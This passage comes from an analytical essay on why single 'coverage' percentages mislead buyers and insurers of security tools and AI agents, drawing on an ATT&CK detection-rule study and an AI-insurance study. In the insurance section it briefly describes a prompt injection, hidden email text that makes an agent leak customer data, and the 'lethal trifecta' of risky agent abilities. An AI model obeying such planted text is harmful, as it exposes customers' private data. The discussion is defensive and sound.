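The last column leaves out rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk. Analysts are less likely to act on alerts from those rules, so about half of the advertised coverage for Splunk and Elastic may have little practical use. In the same analysis, Sigma, a collection of rules contributed by volunteers, covers 79% of the techniques, far more than any commercial product, but its rules may not all go through the same quality checks.

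The label "covered" can mean one rule or many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers misuse trusted system programs, while roughly a tenth of the techniques had only one rule. A buyer who sees only the label can't tell which techniques have one rule and which have many. Even 142 rules may not be enough, because attackers can carry out a technique in practically unlimited ways.

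No product covered 53 of the techniques, or 28%. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and agreed on likely reasons, sometimes more than one for the same technique:

- For 21 techniques, the known detection methods are ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms.
- Thirteen techniques target equipment other than endpoints, such as cloud servers.
- Nine depend on applications or settings that differ from customer to customer.
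- Another nine have detection advice that is too vague to turn into a rule.
- Eight take place on other people's platforms, as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages.

Smaller groups involved hardware, removable drives, human behaviour or long chains of events. For two techniques, the researchers found no reason.

In the terms used for AI risks, techniques that target other equipment or other people's platforms are out of scope for an endpoint product. Those with ineffective detection methods are close to untestable, and those that depend on a customer's applications need better access. Only the two unexplained techniques look like omissions. A buyer who assumed the vendor had neglected all 53 techniques would be wrong about nearly all of them, and a vendor who tried to cover them all could make the product worse by giving analysts too many false alarms.

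Coverage of a technique was also a poor guide to which attacks a product detects. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular hacking groups and pieces of malware, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat.

Some of the disagreement is natural, because a hacking group does many things and each vendor may have written rules for different ones. But the labels also differed for nearly identical rules. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule that raises an alert when someone runs nslookup, a program for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. The rules differ by one option. Elastic classifies the activity as an attacker controlling the machine, and Splunk as an attacker stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, so the two products get credit for different techniques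 while detecting almost the same thing.

The study is limited as evidence about AI lists. It counted rules and labels but didn't run attacks, so it can't show which product detects more attacks. A product without a rule for a named threat may still detect it with a general rule. The rules date from 2022, and the exact percentages have probably changed. But OWASP's AI categories are much broader than ATT&CK's techniques, and if a mark is too coarse for 191 techniques, it is unlikely to work better for ten risks.

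### Purchases, certificates and insurance

Merged labels matter most when someone has to make a financial decision about a system they can't inspect. In a 2020 survey that Virkud and colleagues cite, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products based on advertised coverage, and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". This is one company's impression, but it describes the same mistake as reading "no issue found" as "safe".

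If a buyer of support agents required at least 80% coverage of the Agentic Top 10, whether the invented agent qualified would depend on which percentage was used. It would qualify under two of its five percentages and fail under the other three. The supplier would naturally choose one of the two that qualify.

Insurers face a harder version of the problem, because they promise to pay for failures that perhaps nobody has tested for. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers liability insurance for AI agents, listed at $50 million, and ties it to an audit called AIUC-1. Any audit certificate has to reduce a long record to a yes or no, which is enough for a customer who only needs to know whether a supplier holds it, but not for an underwriter. For the support agent, an underwriter could make repairing ASI01 a condition of the policy, ask about staffing for ASI09, and charge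 more or set a lower limit for ASI08 because nobody knows how far a fault would spread. An underwriter who knew only that the agent was "50% covered" would have no basis for any of these terms.

Insurance policies also have coverage states. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats, including all ten from the Agentic Top 10, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently used public documents to assign each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes, then settled disagreements by discussion.

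*Affirmative* means the insurer publicly claims to cover the threat. *Excluded* means the insurer expressly refuses to. *Silent* means the policy does neither, usually because the insurer wrote it without thinking about AI. For example, suppose hidden text in an email makes an agent give away customer data. A cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access to a computer system", but the insurer and the customer could argue for months about whether an email the agent was supposed to read counts as unauthorized access.

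| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | Left out |

The same 243 combinations can therefore support a claim that insurers cover about a sixth of the field or just over half of it. Leung and colleagues publish both figures and consider the second more meaningful. There is also a case for a third figure, because six of the 26 entries are exclusions, which can never provide affirmative cover. Leaving out their 330 combinations gives 243 of 1,100, or 22%.

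The study carefully separates cover, silence and exclusion, but its fourth code merges two states that call for different treatment. It includes unrelated pairs, such as a policy for deepfakes and the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, as well as pairs for which the researchers lacked public evidence. The best denominator would leave out the unrelated pairs and keep the unknown ones, but it can't be calculated from the totals. If 500 of the 969 pairs with this code were unrelated, the affirmative share of all remaining pairs would be 243 of 930, or 26%.

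"Affirmative" is also an assertion by the seller, like "Covered" in a software vendor's table. Leung and colleagues accept marketing material as evidence, so they treat their affirmative counts as an upper limit and warn that the counts don't predict whether an insurer would pay a particular claim. Counting threats doesn't measure a policy's quality either. AIUC's policy has 44 affirmative codes and Munich Re's aiSure has 12, but aiSure's narrower scope is more precise because it backs a contractual guarantee of a model's performance.

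A customer has to respond to each code differently. If a threat is excluded, the customer can look for separate cover. If the policy is silent, the customer can ask the insurer to clarify the wording before a loss occurs. For some threats, the best response is to change the agent rather than buy insurance. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", software developer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. Attackers can exploit that combination to steal data, so they recommend removing one of the three abilities before relying on a policy. A table that marked everything except affirmative cover as "uninsured" would lead all these customers to look for the same cover.

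### The case for simple labels

Simple labels are popular for good reason, since a manager choosing among twelve suppliers won't read 120 rows of evidence. Virkud and colleagues describe technique coverage as tempting because it seems detailed enough to be meaningful but is simple enough for non-experts to understand. That simplicity is useful, even if it leads people to trust the figure too much.

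NVISO's table for the 2025 web list shows that a simple label can also be fair. It rates five kinds of assessment, including penetration tests, configuration reviews and threat modelling, by how well each can find the problems in a category. One mark means a good chance of finding all or most issues, another means that some issues are likely to be missed, and a cross means that finding them is very unlikely or impossible. A reader can take in the table at a glance because NVISO defines these three marks and gives each kind of assessment its own column. The cross still merges "very unlikely" with "impossible", but in both cases the practical advice is to choose another kind of assessment.

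For coverage of a system, the best short form is probably a count for each state. The support agent's record would become:

*Ten categories: one tested with a finding, two tested without a finding, one partly tested, one not yet tested, two not applicable, one out of scope, one untestable under the given access, one governance-level.*

A manager can read that in about fifteen seconds. Readers can calculate all five percentages from the counts, but they can't recover the counts from a percentage. For example, another agent with four clean tests and six untested categories would also score 40%. Its counts would be completely different, and so would the advice to its owner, who would mainly need to pay for more testing.

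Counts omit the names of the categories. The support agent's counts would be the same if the finding were in Rogue Agents and nobody had yet tested for Agent Goal Hijack. Counts also give a leaked password and a rude reply equal weight. Listing the entry numbers after each count identifies the categories and adds one line. Showing severity takes a sentence about each finding, which is manageable when there are only a few.

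Comparing suppliers with counts is harder than comparing single scores. One supplier may have more findings because its tester had better access, and another may have fewer because its contract excluded the risky parts from testing. A buyer can't rank them without deciding whether the extra findings or the untested parts matter more. With a single score, that decision is built into the formula, so the buyer may not notice that somebody else has made it. Buyers who need a fair comparison would do better to have every supplier tested with the same remit, access and time, so that the counts differ mainly because of differences between the systems.

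Sometimes a one-word label is enough. If the retailer bars agents from going live with an unrepaired finding that could expose customers to fraud, it can mark the support agent "hold". Everyone will understand the label, and the developers will know which finding to repair. This works because "hold" records a decision under a known rule, rather than summarising how much anyone knows about ten different risks.

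The strongest objection to detailed records is that a supplier can lose sales by being honest. A supplier that reports two clean categories out of ten may lose to one that claims "100% coverage" by counting untested categories as covered when it gives a reason for not testing them. Reporting counts doesn't prevent this, because the competitor can still publish 100%.

Admitting a widely known limit may hurt suppliers less than they fear. Detectify sells a scanner, and its page *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 2025 for Modern Application Security* says that the scanner can detect only the visible consequences of insecure design, such as a site that accepts any file a user uploads. The page recommends threat modelling for the rest. This admission probably does Detectify little harm, because every other scanner that works from outside has the same limit, but it would be harder to admit to a gap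 that a competitor had closed.

Some sellers may welcome a change. Virkud and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the vendors they had studied, but reached only one. Its staff were "excited", and its marketing team saw a chance to counter the emphasis that product reports place on ATT&CK coverage. The vendors who didn't respond may have felt differently.

Buyers can remove the penalty for admitting a gap more easily than sellers can, because they can require every bidder to fill in the same form. All suppliers then have to answer the same question about gaps, and none can answer "100%". Buyers would need to do some checking, because a supplier could relabel "not yet tested" as "out of scope" and look more disciplined without running a test. They can discourage this by asking who set the scope and when, and by requesting the contract clause behind every exclusion.
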